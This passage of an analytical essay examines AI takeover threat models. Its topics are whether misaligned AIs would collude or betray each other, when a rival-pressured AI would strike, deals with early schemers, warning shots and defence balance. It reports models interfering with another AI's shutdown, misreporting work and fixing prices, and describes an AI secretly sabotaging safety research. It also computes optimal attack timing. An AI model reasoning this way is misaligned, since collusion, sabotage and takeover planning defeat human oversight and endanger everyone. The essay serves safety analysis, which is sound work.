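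Hanson compared our future among far more capable machines to retirement in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer, but they can live well if the residents respect their property, and Hanson hoped the machines would keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protected us. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs able to merge wouldn't need law to keep the peace. If he is right, AIs would have little reason to defend the courts that Goldstein and Salib want them to share with people.

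Dai also concluded that corrigible AIs, which let people shut them down or change them, seem unable to merge with AIs that aren't corrigible, or aren't corrigible in the same way. He saw this as a competitive disadvantage for controllable AIs. But it would also keep them out of an alliance against people, which helps if there are enough corrigible AIs.

Merging two AIs' goals is harder than it sounds, because the AIs have to agree on the formula that combines the goals as well as the weight each goal gets. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and a tonne of steel makes equal numbers of either. If the merged AI maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × staples, it will make only paperclips, because every tonne scores higher that way. The staple AI would never accept this. If the merged AI instead maximises paperclips<sup>0.6</sup> × staples<sup>0.4</sup>, it will use 60% of the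 steel for paperclips and 40% for staples.

Rival AIs can safely hand their resources to a joint successor only if each can state its own values precisely and verify that the successor has them. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* uses this condition to explain why people would be left out. To meet it, an AI must have solved the alignment problem for itself. People in this scenario haven't solved it, or they would have built an aligned AI.

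The AIs would also have to solve alignment. Training a network doesn't reveal its goals, so an AI that can't solve alignment risks building a successor that betrays it. The AIs also couldn't build the successor while people were still in charge. They would have to take over first, relying on promises that an AI could break if it came out of the takeover stronger than its partners. The post acknowledges that an AI might try to sabotage the successor, but predicts that superintelligences would manage to cooperate, as countries sometimes do with treaties.

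*Cooperation with and between AGI's* takes a middle view. It calls this degree of cooperation unlikely while AIs are near human level, partly because evolution selected people for understanding each other and developers will probably emphasize that skill less. The prediction about developers looks weaker now that OpenAI has trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to collaborate with other agents. According to the post, AIs will probably take an unpredictable length of time to adopt anything like a shared goal, and people might have enough bargaining power during that time to get some of their own values included in it.

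### Who gets to negotiate

AIs from rival developers might unite against people without any of these mechanisms. The *Common-Sense Case* compares people to a tribe whose land two rival colonial powers both want. The tribe offers to help one power trap the other. The offer is reasonable, and the power considers it. But the two powers meet far more often than either meets the tribe, and they share a history and customs that the tribe doesn't know. The power that received the offer hints at it to win a small point in another negotiation. The other guesses the rest and makes a better offer, and they divide the land. They hate each other throughout, but they have more chances to make a deal with each other than with the tribe.

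*Cooperation with and between AGI's* makes a similar point about cats, which have trained people to feed them and often to pay for their medical care. People also cooperate to spay cats, which have no influence over that decision.

The comparison depends on how freely AIs can talk to each other, which people decide, at least at first. People could also send AI advisers to the negotiations if they had any they trusted. A reader of the *Common-Sense Case* argued that partly aligned AIs would ally with people, as the democracies allied in the Second World War, and that the other AIs would form an alliance of convenience against that group. That prediction drops the assumption that AIs share none of our interests.

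### Making collusion difficult

Collusion here means AIs cooperating with each other against the interests of the people they work for. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, rejects the view that it is inevitable. He defended this position in 2022 and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
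|---|---|
| only a few AIs have to join | many AIs have to join |
| it works even if some refuse | it fails unless all take part |
| the AIs have similar histories and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| every AI can talk to every other | information passes through a few limited channels |
| they deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | each decision happens once and they see little |
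| they all know these things | they lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions in the right-hand column. Having several different AIs propose answers and others look for faults should give better answers than using one AI. Suppose ten AI critics examine a harmful plan and each has an independent 20% chance of exposing it. The chance that none of them exposes it is about 11% (0.8<sup>10</sup>). If they share the same blind spots and loyalties, that chance could be as high as 80%.

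Drexler's method is better suited to getting honest answers from untrusted AIs than to stopping AIs that already act freely in the world. A single critic may be enough to expose a flaw, but some AIs refusing to take part won't prevent a takeover if enough others join. For example, the agents that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face didn't stop it.

Yudkowsky replied that if twenty entities much smarter than us can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think we can get them to defect. He accepted that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked what people would do with them to prevent a stronger AI from destroying the world a few months later. Drexler's answer was to have them design and help build strong defences before anyone builds the stronger AI. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* gives his ideas a 50% chance of buying enough time to find a more stable solution, and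 warns that typical developers won't take the precautions unless they worry about collusion.

In a 2022 reply, Christiano argued that Yudkowsky was wrong to focus on what the AIs would want. He pointed out that developers can train an AI to criticise others by keeping whatever changes make its objections more convincing. An AI that held back its best objections would score worse, and training would change it. Christiano therefore thought Yudkowsky's argument needed two separate claims to be true, that AIs will cooperate and that developers can't train them to check each other. Training can only reward objections that people, or AIs they trust, can recognise as good, and it gives less assurance about a model that can tell training from real use.

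Rival AIs might also have reasons to treat people well. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses a simple economic model to argue that, under surprisingly weak conditions, an acquisitive superintelligence would not take everything from people. He draws partly on the economics of competing governments, in which a ruler who takes too much loses people to a neighbour who takes less. This protection would end if the AIs agreed on how much to take, as a cartel agrees on prices, because people would have nowhere better to go.

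### The temptation to betray an ally

The blogger titotal made the case that an alliance of misaligned AIs would fall apart. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips is a threat to one that wants to fill it with pencils, so both know they must eventually fight. Each can attack the other now or wait while they build up their strength against humanity together. His illustrative table gives each AI's chance of ending up in control, in percent, with AI 1's chance first:

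| | AI 2 attacks | AI 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| AI 1 attacks | 20 : 20 | 51 : 10 |
| AI 1 waits | 10 : 51 | 50 : 50 |

If AI 2 waits, AI 1 has a 51% chance of taking control if it attacks and a 50% chance if it waits. If AI 2 attacks, AI 1 has a 20% chance if it attacks and a 10% chance if it waits. Attacking is better either way, so both attack and have a 20% chance each, although they would have had 50% each if both had waited. With these numbers, betrayal also helps people, because the AIs' combined chance of taking control is 100% if both wait, 61% if one betrays the other, and 40% if both attack.

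The result depends on the single percentage point that a surprise attack gains over joint waiting. If we lower 51 to 49, an AI that expects the other to wait does better by waiting too, so joint waiting becomes stable. But mutual attack also stays stable, because 20 is still more than 10, and each AI has to guess what the other will do. If AI 1 thinks AI 2 will wait with probability *q*, waiting gives it 50*q* + 10(1 − *q*) and attacking gives it 49*q* + 20(1 − *q*). Waiting is better only if *q* is above 10/11, or about 91%. If a surprise attack gave the attacker only 40, waiting would be better whenever *q* was above 50%.

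Small changes in what an AI gains from betrayal, or in how well it can predict its partner, determine whether the alliance holds. The programs that Tennenholtz and Oesterheld described would help the AIs by letting them see betrayal in advance. Titotal noted that human partners often rely on a stronger third party to punish cheating, but the third party here would be another AI that wants to destroy them both. He added that an AI posing as people's friend could expose its rivals, weakening them and gaining more trust for itself.

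### What language models have done

Experiments on today's models can't show what superintelligences would do, but the ability to coordinate probably grows gradually, so we might see early signs of it. In 2025 Lewis Hammond and more than forty co-authors published a report on the risks of many advanced AIs interacting. It divides the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven factors that make them more likely, including commitment problems and selection pressures. Reducing one kind of failure can make another worse. For example, AIs that make more credible promises to each other may fight less but collude more.

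Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) tested models from several developers in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying how likely each match was to end after any round. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores, and Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving. The game had no third party who could lose from the models' cooperation, so it didn't test collusion.

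In the same year, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models, also from several developers, write programs that could read each other's code before playing, as in Tennenholtz's setup. The models wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs. This tested program equilibrium only between short programs that a model can read in full, not between the models' own weights.

Price collusion harms customers. In work first published in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two AI agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, though nobody told them to collude and they couldn't talk to each other. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Both agents in the main experiments ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so the result could partly reflect two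 copies reasoning alike.

Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) placed AI sellers in a simulated auction market and found that they colluded more when they could message each other. Collusion also varied with the model and with pressure from simulated authority figures. In 2026 the company Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while running a simulated vending machine business, had persuaded all three of its competitors to charge the same prices. It had been told to do whatever it took to make as much money as possible. Partners in a takeover would have to trust each other until the end, whereas sellers who fix prices share the profit at once and can see if a partner cheats.

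Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models protect each other from people. They gave seven models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, simulated office tasks that could lead to another AI's shutdown. They told each model only about its past dealings with the other AI and never asked the model to protect it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown about 15% of the time if the other AI had been uncooperative, and almost always if it had been cooperative. Some models misreported the other AI's work. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead, and sometimes tried to persuade the user not to go ahead.

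Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the alliance that Yudkowsky predicted, because the models acted against their users without any reward. But each model acted alone, towards an AI that it knew mainly from a written record. The model made no deal and expected nothing in return, and it may have been continuing a story about a helpful colleague. A more direct test would let models from rival developers gain at their users' expense if they all took part, but let any one of them gain more by reporting the others.

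## Waiting or striking early when rivals are coming

A misaligned AI that finds no ally it can trust still has to choose when to act. In Bostrom's account of the treacherous turn, the AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win, and it loses nothing by waiting because no rival is on the way. If other developers are about to produce their own AIs, it faces more competitors the longer it waits. Titotal worked through the consequences in the 2022 essay that contains his payoff table for two allied AIs.

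### What waiting costs

In Titotal's model, which covers takeovers that need years of preparation, an AI has to defeat humanity and then win a war against the other AIs. Its chance of defeating humanity, *p*, starts low and rises as it gathers money, knowledge and equipment. If *n* equally strong AIs are in the race, its chance of ending up in control is *p*/*n*, but *n* also rises over time.

Suppose *p* grows by a factor *a* each year until it reaches 100%, and *n* grows by a factor *b*. While *p* is below 100%, each year of waiting multiplies the AI's final chance by *a*/*b*. The AI should wait if *a* is larger than *b* and attack at once if *b* is larger. Once *p* reaches 100%, further delay only brings more rivals, so an AI that has waited should attack then.

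The table starts with a single AI that has a 1% chance against humanity. The growth rates are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Years before attacking | Final chance if *p* doubles yearly and *n* grows 1.5 times | Final chance if *p* grows 1.5 times yearly and *n* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 6.6 | 6.8% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.06% |

The faster-growing AI is certain to beat humanity after about 6.6 years. Nearly 15 AIs are in the race by then, so its final chance peaks at about 7%. The slower-growing AI has its best chance, 1%, on its first day. If it waited until it was certain to beat humanity, more than 11 years would pass, some 2,600 AIs would be in the race, and its final chance would be 0.04%. Its starting odds don't affect its choice, so it would attack just as early if they were one in 100,000. Without rivals, *n* stays at 1 and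 both AIs wait until they are certain to win, as in the classic stories.

Competition also favours quick plans over reliable ones. For example, the faster-growing AI might have a second plan whose chance of success against humanity triples every year but never exceeds 50%. That chance reaches 50% after about 3.6 years, when only about four AIs are competing, and the AI's final chance is nearly 12%.

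Titotal's curve rises steeply until it reaches 100%, then abruptly stops. A real chance of success would probably level off gradually, because the last few percentage points are the hardest to gain. If *p* follows an S-shaped curve that at first doubles every year, its growth rate is *k*(1 − *p*), where *k* is about 0.69. If *n* grows at a steady rate *r*, the best time to attack is when *p* = 1 − *r*/*k*. If *n* multiplies by 1.5 each year, *r* is about 0.41, and the AI should attack when its chance against humanity is just over 41%, even though it would expect to lose. Waiting for a 99% chance would take another seven years and cut its final chance from about 3.5% to less than 0.5%.

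An AI that overestimated its chance of success would also attack earlier. If the faster-growing AI in the table overestimated its chance fivefold, it would attack when its real chance was only 20%, more than two years before success was actually certain.

### How the race might go

Titotal expected weak AIs to be the quickest to attack. He called this the kamikaze scenario and imagined "a continuous stream of doomed attacks", for example by programs that try to gas their developers or escape onto the internet. An AI whose prospects improve slowly has no reason to wait, because a better AI will soon make its chance of success even smaller.

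The AI's rivals could be newer versions from its own developer. If one version wants red paperclips and an update wants blue ones, the older version gets nothing when the newer one wins. The newer version has fewer bugs and more data, so the older one has to act first or sabotage its replacement. Test builds are in the worst position, since their developers almost always replace them.

An AI could also try to slow the arrival of rivals. It might hack other developers or kill their researchers, but titotal thought the most obvious method was to make people worried about AI safety. The AI could arrange for a competitor to launch an attack that killed hundreds or thousands of people, and the public might then restrict new AIs while keeping the ones that seemed safe. In his example, the slower-growing AI does this in year three, which halves its own chance against humanity but cuts the growth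 of *n* from doubling to 1.2 times a year. If the AI then waits another ten years, its final chance reaches about 2%, twice what it would get by attacking on its first day. If the slowdown takes until year six, 64 AIs are already competing. Its final chance is then at most about 0.6%, even if the operation doesn't reduce its chance against humanity, so it should have attacked at once.

AIs could instead pool their knowledge so that *p* grows faster than *n*, though each would be tempted to betray the others.

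The calculation changes if one blow could defeat humanity and every other AI together. The attacker would no longer have to share its chance with *n* − 1 others, so waiting would again be the better choice. But the other AIs would know this too, and would help people stop whichever AI came closest to being able to strike such a blow. Titotal compared them to crabs in a bucket, which pull down any crab that climbs towards the rim. People would be safer while this lasted, provided that the other AIs noticed the leader in time and could intervene.

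### Whether an early AI would attack

Titotal assumed that a paperclip AI and a pencil AI can never share the universe. A reader replied that two such AIs could agree to split it, perhaps 70 to 30 according to their strength. Sharing would save them a war, but an AI would still lose by waiting while rivals appeared. If an AI values every extra unit of resources equally, a guaranteed fifteenth of the universe is worth as much to it as a one-in-fifteen chance of all of it, so each new rival reduces its prospects as much as it would without sharing. An AI would lose little by waiting only if a small share were enough for it, for example if it wanted its own comfort or better treatment of animals.

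The assumption that all AIs have equal odds is easier to relax. Titotal suggested replacing *n* with an effective number, which grows slowly if early AIs can use their head start and quickly if latecomers are stronger. Copies that want the same state of the world don't increase this number. He also accepted that *n* might barely grow if building such an AI required a huge facility and enormous resources.

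Exponential growth in *n* matters more than he suggested. Epoch AI's index had 18 successive leaders between March 2023 and June 2026, or five or six a year. If *n* grew by six a year instead of doubling, even the slower-growing AI would do better to wait. After 11 years it would be certain to beat humanity but would be competing with about 70 AIs, so its final chance of success would be 1.4%.

Titotal's early AI expects to lose everything when its developer replaces it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a scenario in which an AI in that position never attempts a takeover. (A schemer is an AI that hides its misaligned goals and acts strategically to advance them.) In March 2028, an AI called CoCo-Q does all of its company's software engineering. It would like to take over but knows it can't, so it mostly does its work. Sometimes it quietly sabotages research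 that might expose its goals, in areas where results are hard to check. Nobody learns that it is misaligned. Its successor, CoCo-R, is also misaligned and eventually takes over.

CoCo-Q gains from waiting only if a successor might help it get what it wants. Suppose the successor has a 30% chance of taking over and a 20% chance of sharing CoCo-Q's goals. Waiting then gives CoCo-Q a 6% chance of getting what it wants, so it should wait if attacking has only a 1% chance of success. If the successor has only a 2% chance of sharing its goals, waiting gives it a 0.6% chance, and attacking is better. Redwood Research doubts that successors would usually share an early AI's goals, because training may produce goals almost at random and some AIs would care only about themselves. An early AI could try to shape its successor's goals through training, but it would have to do so secretly, and its own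 developer had already tried to shape an AI's goals this way and failed.

Redwood Research proposes a third option, in which people pay the early AI to cooperate. A company would donate to a foundation that represents the AI's interests, and in return the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report the security flaws it knew about. Titotal's model gives a rough estimate of how much people would need to offer. An AI whose best alternative is a 1% chance of controlling all future resources should accept 2% of them, even if it thinks people are only 60% likely to keep their promise. One with a 7% chance would want more than 11% at the same level of trust. Competition between AIs lowers each one's chance of taking control, so each should accept a smaller share, as long as it believes the offer.

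Trust is the weak point of the proposal. People could use what the AI revealed against it, and the AI might not remember the negotiation. Redwood Research would leave most of the money invested until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that people can visibly complete soon, which require less trust in long-term promises.

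More capable AIs may be less willing to accept being shut down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores what might happen if a misaligned AI resisted its developer's attempt to shut it down, in a scenario with three closely matched companies.

### One critical try or a series of gambles

Yudkowsky wrote in his 2022 list that people have to align AI correctly on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI operates at a level where misalignment would kill everyone. His reason was that nobody could learn from that failure and try again.

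In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith connected this claim to decisive strategic advantage. The standard version concerns the first AI that could take over without help from other AIs. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep any single AI from ever reaching that position, by spreading out power and keeping defences strong. But the defenders may have to rely on AIs that could take over if they all joined forces, so a group may have the advantage even if no single AI does. AIs could also disempower people without coordinating, if enough of them grabbed power at about the same time.

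Carlsmith notes that an AI's ability to take over is a matter of probability, so successive AIs may have better and better chances, with no particular day when one becomes able to win. In Titotal's model, rivals could make some of them try while the chance is still small. If a hundred AIs each attacked with an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. But if people learned enough from each failure to halve the next attacker's chance, the risk from all hundred would be about 2%.

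In his 2022 reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepted that people must get the critical try right, but denied that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. The early attackers titotal describes are relevant only to the second point. If an AI behaves well because it can't win, we learn little about what it would do if it could, whereas a failed attack is direct evidence of its goals.

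However, this evidence comes from a biased sample of AIs. In titotal's model, an AI attacks early if its prospects grow slowly or if it overestimates them. An AI whose prospects grow quickly has reason to stay hidden, so the most dangerous AIs would give the least warning. Developers who caught the AIs that attack early and trained that behaviour away might be left with AIs that wait.

A failed attack could also set off others. Carlsmith suggests that when one AI makes its move, others might join in for a share of the winnings, or act because the first AI's capture would weaken their own position. The time between attempts would matter. If two AIs escape six months apart, people may deal with the first before the second escapes. If they escape within days of each other, people may still be recovering from the first escape when the second happens.

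### Learning from a failed attempt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that people would make good use of such failures. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers usually retrain a badly behaved model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that any disaster people survive will probably come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence. People might then conclude that they need smarter AI, or better protection from human criminals.

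Many people say they will take the danger seriously after a "warning shot". *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects that the term is circular in practice, because it means whatever event would convince the speaker.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) gives a less circular test of whether an event would lead to useful action. The event must be likely, and it must come early enough to act on. It must be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a workable policy must be ready. The post applies the test to pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks, and leaves escaped AIs for later work.

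A failed takeover would meet some of these conditions more easily than an AI-designed pandemic, whose origin might never be clear. Titotal's stream of doomed attacks would be less sudden and surprising, because people could get used to frequent small failures. Backlash is uncertain too. After attackers used Claude in a largely automated cyber operation in 2025, Anthropic argued that the same abilities also made Claude crucial for defence. And if an AI staged an attack to slow its rivals, people might respond with the restrictions it wanted.

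The Hugging Face attack is the closest real case so far, though the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to take over. Planned Obsolescence called it a warning shot that "might be the last one we get", and 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* said it deserved more attention than it had received.

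## Whether defenders with AI can match an attacker with AI

People who survive a failed attack have to be ready for the next one, but unlike the defenders in the classic stories, they might have capable AI of their own. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is optimistic about their chances. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* reports his suggestion that people could counter harmful uses of AI with more powerful defensive AIs. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else, so he wants many people to have capable AI.

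This plan requires a defensive AI that is reliably good, and nobody knows how to make one yet. That AI would also have to stay well ahead of any misaligned one, which depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather not depend on a good AI staying ahead. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, develops an idea he first set out in late 2023, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that are more useful for protecting people than for harming them. His examples include air filters, vaccines that any modern hospital could make, and tools that help communities check claims online. He wants these to keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He also has a political reason, since he expects that if defence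 is hard, people will either fight until the strongest rules or accept a protector who then stays in power permanently.

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that strong AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which is too soon to rebuild the world's defences. He therefore also considered ways to slow dangerous AI down. One was to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that was not enough, he would give governments the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

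### Copying the attacker's strategy

In 2019, Christiano examined the most careful version of the optimistic argument. Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, all 100 players have the same prospects, so the 99 groups together expect 99% of the influence over the future.

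The argument came from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Christiano named its main premise the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

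The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof in game theory. An aligned AI would look for good strategies in the same way as a misaligned one, so it would not have to steal them. If a paperclip-maximizing AI could get rich by starting a car company, an aligned AI could start one too and pay the profits to its owners.

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thought the most important was that people might learn to build capable AI but not aligned AI. If every capable AI wanted paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. Institutions could cause a similar problem, for example if organisations that pursue short-term targets outcompete the rest and society ends up serving those targets. Values also change over generations, and a sixteenth-century noble with precise wishes for the future had no reliable way to make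 his descendants share them.

Three of the failures come from human weaknesses. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten people with a plague, and they couldn't make the same threat in return. If an aligned AI does whatever its owner wants, an attacker can defeat it by changing the owner's mind. A simple ideology such as "make the universe as complex as possible" may also persuade people more easily than subtler values, in which case those who hold the subtler values can't copy its campaign.

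A minority may also be willing to do things that the majority won't. Agents with 1% of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, a strategy that is no use to people who want the world to survive. A reckless agent could use a productive technology that might kill everyone. An AI could also devote a larger share of its resources to influencing the future. If it devotes all of its 1% and people devote only a tenth of their 99%, the AI accounts for about 9% of the total.

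AIs might also coordinate better, because they could write down their goals precisely and agree on a compromise, while 99 groups of people would have to govern joint projects. Christiano's remaining case was that many civilisations like ours may exist inside computer simulations. He had only a weak sense of how that would change the best strategy.

Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He added that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad without copying its strategy. Some readers thought his list showed that the assumption was mostly false.

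The symmetry argument is weakest against a surprise attack. Suppose an AI with 1% of the resources has a 10% chance of killing everyone else in one strike, and otherwise keeps its 1%. Its expected share is then 10.9%, more than ten times the 1% expected under the symmetry argument. People could strike first only if they knew about the AI, and an AI with so few resources has good reason to hide. The argument therefore depends on defences that make a surprise attack unlikely to succeed.

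Dai objected, on different grounds, that an AI that leaves long-term decisions to its owner may lose to one that makes those decisions itself. A person playing chess against a superhuman program may see that it is getting better positions but be unable to stop it without letting another program choose every move. Christiano replied that an aligned AI would know as much as a misaligned one about which resources are useful, and could gather them while its owner stays in control.

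In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asked whether the assumption would fail even if people solved alignment. He worried less about arms races, where all sides would gain by agreeing to stop, than about agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, which he compared to locusts. Most agents want to keep a galaxy's resources for something, but a locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. No treaty would help, because the locust wants to burn resources. Good agents may also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie, or because they take time to think carefully about what is right.

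His remedy was to stop such agents from arising or growing powerful, but an authority strong enough to do that could become tyrannical or end all experiment and growth. One reader of the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence would be easier than attack in space. On that view, ignoring the locusts would lose roughly 20% of the future's value, since they could win only if attack were easier.

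### How investment changes the balance

The offence-defence balance in a field is how easy it is to cause harm compared with preventing it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked how this balance changes when both sides invest more. They used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both models, more investment helped the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high.

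For example, if each side has only a few soldiers along a long border, the attacker can cross where nobody is on guard. Once both sides have enough soldiers to cover the whole border, the attacker has no easy way through.

We can make a similar calculation for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and the defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

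| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Average number of flaws that only the attacker finds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

AI that makes flaws easier to find moves both sides down this table. That helps the attacker until each side finds about half the flaws, and then it helps the defender. But the defender has to find nearly all the flaws. Even in the last row, there is a 63% chance that the attacker has at least one flaw that the defender missed. If each side finds 99.9% of the flaws, that chance falls to about 10%. Getting better tools first also helps the defender. If the defender finds 99% of the flaws while the attacker can still find only half, the attacker has, on average, half a flaw left to use.

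Past technologies give some reason to expect that AI will change the balance between attack and defence little. According to *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that attack and defence both improved greatly in computer security and biology over the last century without the balance shifting much. Part of his evidence is a graph of deaths in conflicts, which shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, made destroying a city far easier than protecting one, yet no country has used them in war since 1945, partly for fear of retaliation. Retaliation might not deter an AI with no cities to lose in the same way.

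### Finding flaws and fixing them

Buterin thinks computer security will eventually favour the defender. He argued this in a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned AI takes over the world in one of two endings. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the response with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin argues that if everyone has good flaw-finding AI, developers can use it on their code before they release it. Part of his evidence is a fall in flaws per thousand lines of code, but this is weak support because he got the figures from an AI research tool. He expects critical systems to become much safer, but accepts that ordinary software may stay flawed because companies will prefer to add features. He says he is more optimistic than most experts.

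In April 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10. As in the classic takeover stories, the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

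The same model also helped defenders, since Anthropic's early partners included makers of operating systems and web browsers. In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to 22 such fixes. Mozilla argued that a program has a finite number of flaws and that defenders could now hope to find them all, which would put Firefox near the bottom of the table.

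But Firefox has a skilled security team and updates itself on most users' computers. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found across many programs were still unfixed. Maintainers have to confirm each report, then write and test a fix, and users have to install it. In 2025, the telecoms company Verizon reported that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the known flaws it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, such as remote-access gateways, and that the median time to fix them was 32 days. In 2017, the WannaCry attack disabled computers in British hospitals that had not installed a fix Microsoft had released about two months earlier.

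All of this is part of the defence time in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, and AI that finds flaws faster shortens only the first step. If fixes reach 90% of computers, the other 10% remain open to every flaw the attacker knows. A two-month head start, like the one Anthropic's partners had, would be enough for Firefox but not for a hospital that updates its machines once a year. Some openings aren't software flaws. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used login details that people had left exposed online.

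### Why biology is harder to defend

A software company can send a fix around the world in hours, but nobody can immunize people that quickly. A disease also spreads without further help from the attacker, so one successful attack may be enough.

Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators approved the first fully tested vaccines about eleven months later. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut that to 100 days. If cases doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in 100 days, turning one case into more than eight billion. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but against a disease that spreads this fast, people need defences that work before they have identified it.

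Buterin proposes three ways to slow the spread of a disease. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that detect infection within hours might cut it threefold by letting people isolate immediately. Strengthening people's immune systems in general might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold if their effects multiply. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would bring that down to one or fewer, and the outbreak would stop growing.

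The result depends on nearly everyone using all three. If each covered only a random half of the population, transmission would fall by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 18, and a person with measles would still infect four to six others. Installing filters and lamps worldwide would normally take many years. Buterin replies that the misaligned AI in *AI 2027* turns forests and fields into factories by 2030, so the world's second-strongest AI should be able to equip our buildings by then. This would work only if the second-strongest AI were on our side.

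Defenders can also make it harder to obtain dangerous material. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders had missed some harmful proteins redesigned by AI. After an update, the software caught about 97% of those most likely to work. That rate would be good against software attacks, but the remaining 3% matter much more in biology because an attacker may need only one.

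Buterin argues that these defences could deter an attack even if they wouldn't give people a clean victory, because an AI that already has a strong position might not risk losing it on an attack with a good chance of partly failing. Commenting on the response, Kokotajlo agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario's single, successful strike. But he doubted that surviving the first strike would be enough, because people would still have to defeat an AI that controlled huge numbers of robots and drones.

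### Whether defenders can trust their own AIs

Buterin's defences depend on three conditions. The attacking AI must not control every country's or city's security forces, be able to hack all their defences at once, or control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to prepare. For the last condition, he suggests giving people AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Someone facing a brilliant manipulator would then have help from an analyst only slightly less capable.

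Kokotajlo asked who would build the analyst. In the scenario's darker ending, no developer has learned to make AI loyal to anyone, and no trustworthy company is close behind the leader. The alignment researcher Abram Demski made a similar point about the other defences. If AI designs them all and the best AIs are allied, those AIs could fail to design whichever defence would stop them, or could design it badly.

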